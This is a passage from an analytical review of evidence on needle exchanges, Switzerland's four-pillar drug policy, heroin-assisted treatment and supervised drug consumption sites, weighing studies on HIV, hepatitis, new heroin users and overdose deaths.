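New Haven's evaluators avoided part of the problem by testing syringes instead of people. Before the program, 67.5% of syringes from the street contained traces of HIV. Within three months of the program's opening, 40.6% of returned syringes did, though the share rose to 48.5% at the end of 1991. The share probably fell from its original level because syringes spent less time in use. The average time between handing out a syringe and getting it back fell from about seven days to two or three, which left fewer chances for an infected person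 to use it. Edward Kaplan of Yale estimated from these data that the program had cut new HIV infections among its clients by a third.

The evaluators showed that the growing share of white clients, who had lower infection rates, could not fully explain the fall in infected syringes. After seven months, nonwhite clients had gone from 83% of the total to 62%, and 43% of syringes were infected. If each group's infection rate had stayed constant, the rate for white clients' syringes would have to be minus 29%. Kaplan's estimate for people is less certain because it comes from a mathematical model, nobody tested the clients, and up to 60% of them dropped out.

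In Tacoma too few injectors had HIV for a useful comparison, so researchers studied hepatitis, which blood tests can detect without relying on what clients tell an interviewer. They compared injectors who had recently become ill to those with no sign of past infection. Of 28 people with hepatitis B, 75% had never used the exchange, compared with 26% of the 38 who were uninfected. After adjustment for age, sex, race and years of injecting, the odds of hepatitis B were 5.5 times as high among people who had never used the exchange, and the odds of hepatitis C were 7.3 times as high. The confidence intervals were very wide, at 1.5 to 20 for hepatitis B and 1.6 to 33 for hepatitis C.

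A 1996 comparison from New York was the first to show clearly lower HIV infection rates among people who used American needle exchanges than among those who did not. *HIV in a Post-Needle Exchange City*, from the BC Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS, reports that two groups of regular exchange users had 1.6 and 1.4 new infections per 100 people per year, compared with 5.3 among non-users.

In Amsterdam, new HIV infections among drug users fell from about 6 per 100 people per year in 1986 to less than 1 from 1997 onwards, according to *Drug Users in Amsterdam*. However, the city offered methadone as well as clean needles. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* reports that, in the same long-running study, people who took full part in these programs caught HIV at less than half the rate of others. Partial participation had no clear effect.

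### Higher infection among exchange users in Montreal and Vancouver

Two Canadian cities produced results that seemed to show the opposite. In Montreal, Bruneau (1997), in *High-Rates of HIV-Infection Among Injection-Drug Users Participating in Needle Exchange Programs*, studied 1,599 injectors who joined between September 1988 and January 1995. About 11% already had HIV, and another 89 people caught it during an average follow-up of 22 months. Exchange users did worse in all three of Bruneau's analyses:

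- On joining the study, people who had recently used an exchange had 2.2 times the odds of already being infected.
- Among those who were not yet infected, the estimated probability of catching HIV over the follow-up was 33% for exchange users and 13% for non-users.
- When Bruneau compared people who caught HIV with similar people who did not, consistent exchange use went with 10.5 times the odds of infection (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 41).

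The first and third figures are adjusted for known differences in risk between the groups, so the gap is hard to attribute to chance or to any difference that Bruneau could measure well.

Vancouver had the largest needle exchange in North America, handing out more than 2 million needles a year. HIV was rare among the city's injectors at first, and people credited the exchange, according to *A review of the evidence for the effectiveness of primary prevention interventions*. Then an outbreak began in 1994. Strathdee (1997), in *Needle Exchange Is Not Enough*, studied 1,006 injectors and found that 23% had HIV and 88% had hepatitis C. She estimated 18.6 new HIV infections per 100 people per year, though from only 24 cases. Frequent visits to the exchange were among the independent predictors of having HIV. But 92% of the sample had used the exchange, so frequent visitors could be compared with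 few people other than less frequent visitors.

People who use a needle exchange can have a higher rate of HIV infection than other injectors even if the exchange lowers the risk for every one of them. Suppose a city has 100 high-risk injectors, of whom 20% would catch HIV in a year, and 100 low-risk injectors, of whom 4% would. An exchange attracts 80 of the high-risk injectors and 20 of the low-risk ones, and cuts each client's risk by a quarter. Over the year, its clients then have 12.6 infections per 100 people and the other injectors have 7.2. A researcher who compared these rates might blame the exchange for the difference, although it prevented about four infections.

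There were good reasons to expect this pattern in Montreal. The National Research Council panel, which had seen early results, noted that the exchange was open in the middle of the night in an area known for prostitution. Injectors elsewhere in the city could buy syringes at a pharmacy without a prescription, so those with steadier lives had little need for the exchange. People who got all their sterile needles from the exchange were at much lower risk than people who used several sources. San Francisco had a similar gap, with yearly infection rates of about 3% for people who had ever used an exchange and 0.5% for people who never had, according to an appendix to the panel's report. The San Francisco researchers also attributed the difference to high-risk clients.

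The most direct test was Martin Schechter and colleagues' *Do needle exchange programmes increase the spread of HIV* (1999), which followed 694 injectors in Vancouver who did not have HIV at the start. Over 15 months, 11.8% of those who visited the exchange at least weekly became infected, against 6.2% of the rest. The frequent visitors were younger and more likely to inject cocaine often, sell sex, lack stable housing and have been in jail recently. Schechter's team used a statistical model to predict how many infections a group with these characteristics should have. The model predicted 48 infections and there were 47, whereas the real number should have been higher than the prediction if visiting the exchange was itself dangerous.

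The study was too small for the close match to be strong evidence. Chance alone could have produced anything from about 35 to 62 infections, so the exchange might have raised or lowered infections by a quarter without the test detecting it. A second weakness matters more for risk compensation. If the model adjusted for how often people injected cocaine, as seems likely, it would have counted any infections from extra injecting as an effect of cocaine, even if the exchange had encouraged that injecting.

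Schechter's team had a partial answer to this. They compared the same people at the start and their first follow-up visit, and found no increase in risky behaviour among frequent visitors to the exchange, including those who had started injecting after it opened. They also checked whether the exchange spread HIV by introducing high-risk users to one another. Only one of 498 people said they had met a new sharing partner there.

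Hyshka, Strathdee and colleagues (2012) reviewed 15 years of research in *Needle Exchange and the HIV Epidemic in Vancouver* to explain why so many needles did not stop the outbreak. They blamed cocaine and the program's own rules. People inject cocaine far more often than heroin, and Vancouver's exchange at first allowed each person two syringes a day. It raised the limit to four, and then to eight by 1995, according to *Scoping out the literature on mobile needle and syringe programs*. Some injectors also had trouble finding the van in the evening, when it was often the only source of clean needles. Hankins (1997), an epidemiologist in Montreal, also warned that exchanges might be less effective for people who inject cocaine. The 2012 review is not fully independent, because some of the researchers who wrote it had run the original studies. But Strathdee had more reason than most to defend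 her first result, and she did not read it as evidence of harm.

Infections later fell in both cities while the exchanges stayed open. *Measuring progress towards reaching zero new HIV acquisitions among key populations* estimates that yearly HIV infections among Montreal's injectors dropped from a peak of about 70 to about 2 in 2020. In Vancouver, new hepatitis C infections fell from 37 per 100 people per year in 1997 to about 1 in 2011, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. The share of drug users who had stopped injecting for at least six months rose from 1% in 1996 to 45% in 2011. Thomas Kerr, one of the researchers, said the data "conclusively" showed that harm reduction had worked, but Vancouver changed several policies over those years and the figures include no comparison city, so they can't prove that. Still, they make it hard to believe that the exchange was driving people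 to inject.

The best explanation for the Canadian results is that the exchanges attracted clients who were already at high risk. This is well supported in Vancouver but less settled in Montreal, where the gap was larger and remained after extensive adjustment. Media Awareness Project's *Needles tradein failing* reports that Bruneau did not think the finding was a reason to close exchanges. In later work, summarised in *New pandemics*, she confirmed that Montreal had put its exchanges where injectors were concentrated. She also found that people who always got their syringes from the same source were less than half as likely to report high-risk injecting. Neither city's early studies showed that the exchange had reduced HIV.

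### Strengths and gaps in the record

In studies by several research groups across many cities, exchange clients reported sharing fewer needles and injecting about as often as before. Nearly all of this evidence is observational. Researchers have generally considered it unethical to assign injectors at random to go without clean needles, so they compared clients with their own earlier behaviour or with people who did not use the exchanges. The 1995 panel accepted that no single study was conclusive, so it checked whether different kinds of evidence from the same city were consistent. It chose New Haven and Tacoma because researchers had studied them most thoroughly. This method is sensible, but closely studied programs may also be better run than most. In *The Lancet* in 1997, in a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, Hurley, Jolley and Kaldor noted that the panel had called exchanges effective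 while acknowledging that the evidence was weak.

Most figures on behaviour come from interviews with clients who valued the service, and some may have given the answers they thought interviewers wanted. This could explain why reported sharing fell, but it explains less well why Tacoma's exchange users had less hepatitis. After Victoria, British Columbia, lost its fixed exchange, the proportion of injectors who shared needles rose from under 10% in early 2008 to 20% in late 2010, while it stayed fairly low in Vancouver, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Peer Reviewed Research About Syringe Service Programs*. These were also self-reports, but people who had lost a service had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they shared.

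The evidence is weakest on people who had never injected. The National Research Council panel found so little data on this group that it called any conclusion "theoretical at best", yet it also concluded that exchanges do not increase the number of new injectors. Its main theoretical argument was that people almost never begin their drug use by injecting, so cleaner needles should not lead someone who uses no drugs to start. That argument is persuasive for people who use no drugs, but less so for those who already smoke or snort heroin.

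The average age of injectors is also a very insensitive measure. Suppose a city has 10,000 injectors with an average age of 38, and 300 people normally start each year at about 20. If an exchange led 10% more people to start, the 30 extra beginners would lower the average age by about three weeks, which no survey of the period could have detected. Amsterdam's falling share of young users is stronger evidence, but heroin may have been losing its appeal to young people anyway, and there was no similar city without an exchange for comparison. The economist Analicia Packham later used population-wide data to argue that American exchanges had increased opioid deaths.

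More recent reviewers have been stricter about which studies they include. Mackey, Beech and Williams (2023) searched 3,743 records for *Effectiveness of Syringe Services Programs*, a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They excluded two of the best-known early studies, a 1991 evaluation of the Amsterdam exchange and the 1996 New York study, because of their designs. They also excluded a Spanish study, *More free syringes, fewer drug injectors*, because its outcome was not eligible. The number of people who inject therefore seems to have been outside the review's scope, although it is central to the objection.

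The evidence on hepatitis C is more mixed than Tacoma's results suggest. One study, which Mackey and colleagues excluded because of its design, reported minimal HIV transmission but persistently high hepatitis C transmission among users of a Swedish exchange. Hepatitis C passes more easily than HIV through shared injecting equipment, so occasional sharing may be enough to keep it spreading even where an exchange has controlled HIV.

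## Switzerland's four-pillar drug policy, 1987 to 2026

Researchers who studied the early needle exchanges learned little about whether the programs led anyone to start injecting. Switzerland has better evidence on new users because researchers there estimated how many people began using heroin each year, before and after the country adopted large-scale harm reduction. Swiss police kept arresting dealers and users throughout, so harm reduction operated alongside an enforced ban.

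### Open drug scenes in Zurich

From the late 1970s, Zurich had open drug scenes, where crowds gathered to sell and use drugs in public. When the police dispersed them, they met again somewhere else. *From the Mountaintops* (Csete, 2010), a sympathetic history published by the Open Society Foundations, reports that a federal act of 1975 rejected the provision of syringes and made it hard for doctors to prescribe methadone, an opioid substitute for heroin. In the mid-1980s, the medical director of the canton (one of Switzerland's 26 states) threatened to revoke the licence of any doctor who gave out syringes. About 300 doctors said they would do it anyway, and the cantonal parliament sided with them.

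In 1987 Zurich began to tolerate drug use in the Platzspitz, a park beside the main station. Csete reports that up to 1,000 users a day came at the park's peak, while other accounts say several thousand. From 1988 to early 1992 a medical team there responded to 6,700 overdoses, vaccinated thousands of people against hepatitis B and gave out about 10 million syringes. Still, people kept dying, and about 22% of the people health workers reached in 1990 had HIV.

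Waal, Clausen and colleagues (2014), in *Open drug scenes*, studied Zurich and four other European cities that had largely got rid of such scenes. They think low prices and the absence of police attracted users, and that services offered inside a scene may have attracted more. This gives some support to opponents of harm reduction. But a scene can grow by drawing in people who already take drugs elsewhere, and more than half of the young people in the Platzspitz came from rural or semi-rural areas outside the city.

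The city shut the park on February 5, 1992. It put up an iron gate and offered hardly any medical or social care to the people it turned out, according to Swissinfo, the international arm of the Swiss public broadcaster. Most towns in the canton had agreed to provide drop-in centres, housing and work for their own drug users, but few neighbourhoods would accept the services. The crowd moved to Letten, a disused railway station on the river, and the problems got worse. Residents near Letten told the government they had raised $180,000 and were ready to break up the scene themselves.

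Zurich closed Letten in February 1995, and this time no large scene replaced it. In the three years between the two closures, doctors had greatly expanded methadone treatment, so users who lost their dealers could get a legal substitute. One new program with few entry requirements took on 800 patients in its first year. Waal and colleagues think such easy access is most likely a precondition for closing a scene.

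### How the four pillars worked together

The cantons asked the federal government for help in 1991, and the Federal Office of Public Health then set up a national program. *Current trends in illegal drug use and drug related health problems*, by De Preux, Dubois-Arber and Zobel, describes the program as resting on four pillars. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member executive, formally endorsed the model in 1994.

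| Pillar | Who was responsible | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Federal health office, cantons and cities | Tried to keep people from starting |
| Treatment | Clinics and private doctors | Prescribed methadone to more than 18,000 patients by 2000, and heroin to a small minority |
| Harm reduction | Cities, charities, pharmacies and some prisons | Supplied syringes and ran supervised consumption rooms |
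| Law enforcement | Mainly the cantonal police | Arrested dealers and users, and broke up public gatherings |

Cantons could opt out of harm reduction measures and kept control of day-to-day policing. Law enforcement remained the most expensive pillar. *Assessing Drug Problems and Policies in Switzerland, 1998-2007* (Reuter and Schnoz, 2009), an evaluation commissioned by the federal health office, reports that police arrested roughly 40,000 people for drug offences each year. About 80% of arrests were for possession, and most of those were for cannabis and ended in a fine. Fewer than 2,000 people a year received a prison sentence. Swiss police nevertheless made more arrests per head for simple cannabis possession than American police did.

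Getting the police and the health services to cooperate took some effort. Zurich officials told Waal and colleagues that the police had at first seen the drug scenes as a social problem, while social workers had seen them as a public order problem, so each expected the other to deal with them. Daily meetings between police, social workers and health workers helped them accept joint responsibility. The city also created outreach teams that worked closely and shared information with the police. The teams offered treatment and shelter, but the city did not tolerate dealing or large gatherings in public. Users who kept causing trouble could end up in a "relocation centre" and sometimes in treatment they had little choice about.

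This cooperation was partly coercive, but it answers some of Scott Burris's concern that enforcement undermines harm reduction, because drug users may reach a clinic sooner if the police steer them there.

### Heroin-assisted treatment

Methadone does not work for everyone. In heroin-assisted treatment, doctors prescribe pharmaceutical heroin to long-dependent users who have failed in other programs. *Zurich’s radical response to Europe’s drug crisis tested by surge in use* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports from Crossline, a Zurich clinic where a patient's own doctor, the health authorities and the clinic's staff all check that the patient is suitable.

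In the trials that began in 1994, patients injected at the clinic while staff watched. Staff adjusted each patient's dose until it held steady, usually after two or three months. Patients did not keep wanting larger amounts, although opponents had feared that a guaranteed supply would have this effect. Patients also received psychological and social support. Today some patients at Crossline, including bankers, collect a week's supply at a time. The clinic helps patients who want to quit but does not require anyone to do so.

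The first trials took in about 1,000 people in Zurich, Bern, Basel and Geneva. Patients used less illicit heroin and even less illicit cocaine, and none of the prescribed heroin turned up on the black market, according to Csete. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, an article in favour of heroin treatment, gives these changes among patients:

| Outcome | Before | After |
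|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 14% | 32% |
| Unemployed | 44% | 20% |
| Shoplifting | 35% | 16% |
| Burglary | 7% | 0% |

No patient died of an overdose of prescribed drugs. But people tend to enter treatment when their lives are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. The World Health Organization reviewed the trials in 1999 and confirmed that patients reported better health and less crime. It objected that the main trial had no proper comparison group, so nobody could tell whether heroin worked better than other treatments, or whether the heroin or the accompanying support had helped the patients.

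Dutch and German researchers later dealt with part of this objection by randomly assigning patients to heroin or oral methadone, as *Heroin-assisted treatment in Switzerland* (2010) notes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how much they would have improved anyway. But patients still know which drug they are getting, and those who hoped for heroin may drop out if they get methadone, which would skew comparisons of how long patients stay in treatment. Both countries have since made heroin treatment part of their health systems.

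Most Swiss patients who leave heroin treatment move to methadone or an abstinence program, but Reuter and Schnoz found no evidence on whether they do better there than they otherwise would. Heroin treatment reaches only about 5% of people dependent on opioids, while methadone reaches more than half. Trials of heroin treatment cannot show whether it leads other people to start using heroin, because every participant is already a long-term user.

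### The national votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures, and both opponents of harm reduction and supporters of legalization did so.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | End heroin treatment and most harm reduction | 70% voted no |
| 1998 | Legalize drugs under state regulation | A large majority voted no |
| 1999 | Keep heroin treatment on a permanent basis | 54% voted yes |
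| 2008 | Write the four pillars into the narcotics law | 68% voted yes |
| 2008 | Decriminalize cannabis | 33% voted yes |

Voters repeatedly supported harm reduction while refusing to lift the bans. The campaign for the 2008 law relied heavily on public order. One poster showed a mother with a baby and said she wanted parks free of syringes. The votes show that harm reduction had lasting political support, but they are weak evidence that it worked, because most voters could see whether drug users had left the parks but not how many people had started using heroin.

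### Estimating how many people started using heroin

Carlos Nordt and Rudolf Stohler of Zurich's Psychiatric University Hospital published an estimate of that number in *The Lancet* in 2006. Nobody records when a person first takes heroin, so they used the register that Swiss law requires to be kept of everyone who receives methadone or a similar substitute. The Zurich data came from 21 institutions and 309 doctors in private practice, according to Patient Care Online's *Swiss 'Medicalization' of Heroin Leads to Fewer New Users*. Swissinfo's *Heroin loses its attraction* reports that the researchers knew the first year of regular heroin use for 7,256 patients, 76% of those treated between 1991 and March 2005.

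Counting patients by the year they started using heroin gives a rough number of new users for each year. The count is too low, because recent starters may not have sought treatment yet and earlier ones may have died or quit without seeking it. *Estimating incidence trends in regular heroin use in 26 regions of Switzerland* (Nordt, Landolt and Stohler, 2009) explains how the method corrects for both, using data from 11 cantons.

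- **Recent starters.** Of the users who entered treatment within ten years, about half did so within two. If 75 patients say that they started two years ago, the estimate for that year is about 150.
- **Earlier starters.** The researchers assumed that 4% of users died or quit each year. Over 20 years that leaves 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. If 44 people who entered treatment in 1997 had started in 1977, the estimate for 1977 is therefore 100.

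The number of new users in the canton of Zurich rose from 80 in 1975 to 850 in 1990, then fell to 150 in 2002, according to Drug War Facts, which reprints parts of the 2006 paper. The foreword to Csete's history gives the 1990 and 2002 figures as if they covered the whole country. The later study estimated that the national number peaked at about 3,675 in 1990 and fell to about 1,000 a year from 2001.

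Critics had predicted that harm reduction would make heroin look safe and so attract new users. Low-threshold methadone reached Zurich in 1991, heroin treatment followed in 1994, and by 2002 the number of new users was 82% below its peak. Harm reduction could still have attracted some new users, though clearly too few to reverse the decline. In 2002, 150 people started using heroin. If only 100 would have started without harm reduction, it increased the number of new users that year by 50%.

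The estimate also depends on people seeking treatment. If young users in the late 1990s waited longer to do so than earlier users, the method would count too few of them. In the 11-canton study, 47% of patients had no usable starting year recorded. But other evidence supports the direction of the trend. Reuter and Schnoz report that the median age of people in treatment rose from 26.5 in 1994 to 30.5 in 2006, and that drug deaths fell from 350–400 a year in the early 1990s to 150–200 in the following decade.

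The critics also predicted that harm reduction would prolong addiction, and the Swiss data are less reassuring on this point. If only 4% of users die or quit each year, half are still using after 17 years. Without a similar figure from before methadone became widely available, nobody can say whether the policy lengthened addiction. Some lengthening would be expected anyway, as with naloxone, because more users stayed alive.

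### Other explanations for the fall in new users

The most popular explanation for the fall in new heroin users is that young people stopped seeing the drug as rebellious once addicts became patients queuing at a clinic. Ambros Uchtenhagen, who wrote a history of the heroin trials, told Csete, "It wasn't sexy anymore." If so, harm reduction made heroin less attractive, the opposite of what critics feared. But the number of new users peaked in 1990, before methadone treatment expanded and four years before the heroin trials, so this change of image could have sped up the fall but not started it.

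Nordt and Stohler offered two explanations, unrelated to harm reduction, for why fewer people started using heroin, in a passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Decline in Problematic Heroin Use*. The first is that people usually start through friends, so an epidemic slows when users run out of friends willing to try the drug. The second is that the next generation sees what heroin did to the previous one and stays away. Both would fit the ageing of the Swiss heroin population. People born between 1965 and 1968 were the worst affected, with about 2,800 users from each year of birth. The average starter was always about 21, so the ageing shows that later groups of 21-year-olds were less interested in heroin. It does not by itself explain why fewer of them started.

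The timing fits poorly with tougher policing as the cause of the fall in new heroin users. In *Low-threshold methadone treatment, heroin price, police activity and incidence of heroin use*, Nordt and Stohler (2009) found that the street price of heroin in Zurich had already fallen from 700 to 60 francs during the 1980s. Recorded possession offences rose from 1991 and peaked in 1997, but the price did not rise. Cheap heroin may have helped the epidemic grow, but the number of new users later fell by four-fifths even though heroin stayed cheap.

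Reuter and Schnoz point to similar falls in heroin addiction in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, which treated heroin users very differently. The 2006 paper claimed that only Zurich had seen new users fall by a factor of four within a decade, but later Spanish estimates cast doubt on this. *A multi-state model to estimate incidence of heroin use* puts the Spanish rate at around 1.5 new users per 1,000 people aged 10 to 44 in the late 1980s and at 0.24 in 1998, a fall by a factor of about six. A general European decline therefore seems likely to explain much of Zurich's fall. The comparison gives harm reduction less credit, and it does not rule out that Swiss numbers would have fallen somewhat faster without it.

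Comparisons within Switzerland are evidence against a large effect in either direction. New heroin use peaked at about the same time in nearly every canton, although only German-speaking areas had open drug scenes and only about half of the cantons offered heroin treatment. By the early 2000s, rates of new use were low everywhere. This comparison is a rough version of difference-in-differences, and it is more informative about heroin treatment than about methadone, which doctors prescribed across the country.

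### Separating harm reduction from enforcement

The four pillars arrived at about the same time, so the Swiss record cannot show how much each contributed. This limits its value to anyone who wants to combine societal adaptation to AI with capability restriction. A comparison of five cities by Waal and colleagues helps a little. It found that none had ended its open drug scene through services or policing alone. Vienna ended its scene without heroin treatment or consumption rooms, so neither was essential. But all five cities had easy access to methadone or a similar drug, needle programs, shelters and police who broke up gatherings, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these measures. Waal and colleagues also chose the cities because they had succeeded, which would have excluded any city that combined the same measures and failed.

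The evidence is strongest for the modest claim that harm reduction and strict policing can coexist. Switzerland greatly expanded harm reduction while its police remained among the strictest in western Europe, and thousands of users still came forward for treatment. Reuter and Schnoz were reluctant to credit Swiss policy with the fall in heroin use, but they accepted that methadone and heroin patients were healthier and committed fewer crimes. It is much less certain that the arrests also reduced drug use. In *Expert*, a February 2026 Swissinfo interview, Frank Zobel of the charity Addiction Switzerland argues that prohibition is still the country's main strategy and keeps many people from using drugs, but also drives users into hiding.

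### Crack cocaine and the return of public drug use

Crack, a smokable form of cocaine, has put new strain on the policy because the treatment pillar includes little for people who use it. Doctors can prescribe methadone to suppress the craving for heroin for many hours, but they have no established substitute for crack, which wears off so quickly that some users smoke it every two hours.

Crack appeared around the Bäckeranlage, a park in Zurich, in 2023. The city blamed the closure of a nearby drop-in centre, according to Swissinfo's *Open drug use in Zurich city centre on the rise*. By July 2026 about 400 people addicted to crack were in the city centre, around half of them from elsewhere, and the drop-in centres were full. Police had increased patrols and identity checks at several hotspots. The city also tolerated small-scale dealing inside the centres to keep it off the streets. This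 compromise between harm reduction and law enforcement would have been hard to defend in 1992. The local parliament rejected calls from the Swiss People's Party for tougher measures, including expulsions.

Geneva has been hit harder. At Quai 9, a centre near its main station, the share of clients who used crack rose from 25% in 2019–2020 to 62% from 2022, according to tportal's *Kokain na recept*, a Croatian news report. Crack has also spread to small towns and to rural areas that have no harm reduction services, so falling prices are a more likely cause than the centres. A gram of cocaine in Lausanne costs at most half what it did in 2018, according to Watson's *Les villes suisses se préparent à l'arrivée d'une drogue redoutable*, an article on a report by Addiction Switzerland.

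Geneva plans to try the heroin model on crack users in 2027. Two or three patients at first, and later 10 to 20, will inhale pharmaceutical cocaine from a modified e-cigarette at the university hospital. They will have three sessions a day, each with two inhalations 40 minutes apart, along with psychological and social support. Marc Vogel, an addiction doctor in Basel, doubts that the principle will carry over to cocaine, because it is unclear whether any supervised dose can leave a patient satisfied (Groove, *Ärztlich begleitete Kokainabgabe*, 2026). If none can, patients may add the clinic's cocaine to the crack they buy on the street. The first evaluation, due in the second half of 2027, will assess how much street crack they still use.

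## Supervised drug consumption sites, 1986 to 2026

At a supervised consumption site, people use drugs they have brought with them while staff stand by to treat overdoses. Bern opened one in 1986, eight years before the Swiss government endorsed the four pillars. Risk compensation is more plausible here than with needle exchange, because a user with a nurse nearby could take a larger dose and expect to survive it.

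### What happens during a visit

The Week's *Britain's first drug consumption room* describes a visit to the Thistle, which opened in Glasgow in January 2025. Staff give each visitor a needle, a spoon, swabs and advice on technique, and can use an infrared scanner to find a vein. The visitor then injects in one of eight mirrored booths. If someone overdoses, staff usually give oxygen or naloxone. After injecting, visitors can rest in a recovery area and then move to a lounge, where nurses and mental health workers treat wounds and make referrals to housing or rehabilitation. Many Canadian sites also let people swallow or snort drugs, though fewer allow smoking, according to *The Ontario Integrated Supervised Injection Services Cohort Study*.

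Staff at Sydney's site have supervised more than 1.35 million injections and managed over 12,000 overdoses in 25 years without a death. The Week cites an estimate that about one in 15 overdoses outside such sites is fatal. At that rate, about 800 people would have died in Sydney. That figure is probably too high, because staff step in at the first sign of trouble and so count mild cases that would have passed without help.

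Still, the risk of dying from an injection inside a site is close to zero, and no realistic rise in supervised injecting could cancel that gain. Injections elsewhere are as dangerous as before. Suppose a site takes in 5% of a city's injections and makes them perfectly safe. Overdose deaths fall by 5% if nothing else changes, but a 5.3% rise in unsupervised injections would cancel the reduction. A small change in drug use across the city could therefore erase the site's benefit, and such changes are hard to measure.

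### The spread from Bern to Glasgow

The Week calls Bern's site the world's first. However, *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023) dates the first officially acknowledged site to the Netherlands in the 1970s. A site opened in Sydney in 2001. In September 2003 Vancouver opened Insite, the first legal site in North America, in the Downtown Eastside, a neighbourhood with an open drug market. Insite received its legal exemption on condition that researchers rigorously evaluate it, according to *Methodology for evaluating Insite* (Wood, Kerr and colleagues, 2004).

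Ontario's first site opened in 2017. New York's two sites, the first that an American government had sanctioned, opened on November 30, 2021, inside existing needle exchanges in East Harlem and Washington Heights. Giglio, Mantha and colleagues (2023), in *The Nation's First Publicly Recognized Overdose Prevention Centers*, attribute the timing partly to political will near the end of Mayor Bill de Blasio's term. The Scottish and British governments argued for years over a site in Glasgow, first proposed in 2016, until Scotland's chief prosecutor stated that prosecuting people for possessing drugs inside the building was not in the public interest. More than 100 sites now operate worldwide.

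### Relapse, quitting and first injections in Vancouver

Opponents of Insite feared that former drug users would relapse and that current ones would put off quitting. *Impact of a medically supervised safer injection facility on community drug use patterns* (Kerr, Stoltz and colleagues, 2006) examined both fears using interviews with 871 injectors from the wider community, whether or not they used Insite. It compared each person's answers in the first and second halves of the year to March 2003, and did the same for the following year, when Insite opened at the halfway point.

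| Change during the year | Year before | Year of opening | Rough 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former injectors who relapsed | 17% | 20% | −4 to +12 |
| Injectors who stopped | 17% | 15% | −7 to +3 |
| Started binge drug use | 13% | 8% | −10 to −2 |
| Started smoking crack | 21% | 29% | −1 to +16 |
| Started methadone | 11% | 7% | −9 to +1 |

Kerr's team ran no significance tests, because many people appeared in both years. Instead, the team called a change substantial if it exceeded five percentage points, and concluded that Insite "had not prompted 'risk compensation'". The intervals in the last column are approximate because they were calculated from the published counts as if the two years were separate groups.

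The data don't support such a firm conclusion. Under the five-point rule, relapse could have risen from 17% to 21%, an increase of nearly a quarter, and still counted as no substantial change. The rough interval allows a rise to 28%. Relapse, quitting and methadone all moved slightly in the direction opponents had predicted, though each change could easily be due to chance. Two other changes passed the threshold, a fall in bingeing and a rise in crack smoking. Kerr's team took the first as evidence against risk compensation, but thought Insite unlikely to have caused the second because it did not allow smoking on the premises. That explanation is reasonable, but without a comparison city, the fall in bingeing may also have had nothing to do with Insite. The study also covered only the first six months after Insite opened.

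For *Circumstances of First Injection Among Illicit Drug Users*, Kerr, Tyndall and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,065 randomly recruited Insite clients. The median client had been injecting for 15.9 years. One man said he had first injected at Insite, and another 14 people had started elsewhere since it opened. Applied to all of Insite's roughly 5,000 clients, that rate gives about 5 first injections on the premises (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). By comparison, the team estimated that about 100 of Vancouver's 1,250 street youths started injecting each year.

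This is good evidence that Insite was not a place where beginners learned to inject, but its rules would have kept most of them out anyway, because first-time visitors had to sign a statement that they had injected before. The comparison with street youths adds little, because people who have already injected for 16 years cannot become new injectors. The survey also could not reach people who never went to Insite but started injecting because its existence made injecting seem safer or more acceptable.

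The evidence on quitting is somewhat more favourable to the sites. *Injection drug use cessation and use of North America's first medically supervised safer injecting facility* (DeBeck, Kerr and colleagues, 2011) followed 1,090 Insite clients. Regular visitors entered addiction treatment at 1.33 times the rate of other clients (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.72), and those who had seen Insite's addiction counsellor at 1.54 times the rate (1.13 to 2.08). People in treatment were more likely to stop injecting for at least six months. However, people who already want to quit are more likely to talk to a counsellor, so Insite may have caused only part of the difference.

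Clients' own accounts are consistent with this. Of 41 people at a site in Copenhagen, 27 thought they injected as often as before, 5 less often and 2 more often, according to *Self-reported changes in drug use behaviors and syringe disposal methods*. Twenty-six said their injections were less rushed or stressful.

The same small group at the British Columbia Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS designed Insite's evaluation and wrote most of the early papers about it. They published their methods in advance so that others could scrutinise them, and nothing suggests that they misreported their data. But Insite's legal survival depended on the evaluation, and many choices, such as the five-point threshold, required judgement. Findings from researchers elsewhere therefore deserve extra weight, and those researchers have mostly found smaller effects on overdose deaths.

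### Overdose deaths near the sites and across whole provinces

In 2011 Brandon Marshall and colleagues compared overdose deaths near Insite with those in the rest of Vancouver. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, which draws on earlier reviews, reports that the death rate within 500 metres fell by 35% after Insite opened, from 253.8 per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 187.3 to 320.3). *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) notes that Marshall's team found no such link with Insite beyond 500 metres.

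The 35% figure is probably too high. The width of the confidence interval implies that fewer than 60 people died in the area during the earlier period, so chance could have moved the rate a lot. Vancouver also placed Insite where deaths were exceptionally common. Unusually high death rates tend to fall anyway, and the rest of the city was too different to show how far this one would have fallen without Insite. Gariépy and colleagues report that only about 5% of injections in the Downtown Eastside were supervised. If those injections were as dangerous as the average, making them safe would cut deaths by about 5%. Insite may have attracted the people at greatest risk, and the supervised share was presumably higher close by, but these effects would have to be very large to explain a 35% fall.

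Reviewers disagree about whether overdose deaths fell after the Sydney site opened. Gariépy and colleagues report no change in local deaths, while the review that reports the Vancouver figure describes a fall from four a month to one in the immediate vicinity. Australia's heroin supply had collapsed months before the opening, so even a real fall would be hard to attribute to the site.

Gariépy and colleagues found six studies, all Canadian, of deaths in the wider population since 2016, when overdose deaths in Canada began to surge. The table shows results from four of them.

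| Place and period | Compared with | Change in overdose deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2015–2017 | Similar areas without sites | Monthly trend per 100,000 people: −0.08 (−0.23 to 0.09) |
| Ontario, 2014–2021 | A weighted blend of areas without sites | No change per extra hour of booth time (0.000 to 0.000) |
| Edmonton, 2013–2019 | Its own past | −5.9 a month (−8.9 to −2.9) |
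| Calgary, 2013–2019 | Its own past | −1.7 a month (−4.5 to 0.9) |
| Lethbridge, 2013–2019 | Its own past | 0.0 a month (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Toronto, within 500 m of a site, 2017 and 2019 | Its own past | −67% (p = 0.04) |
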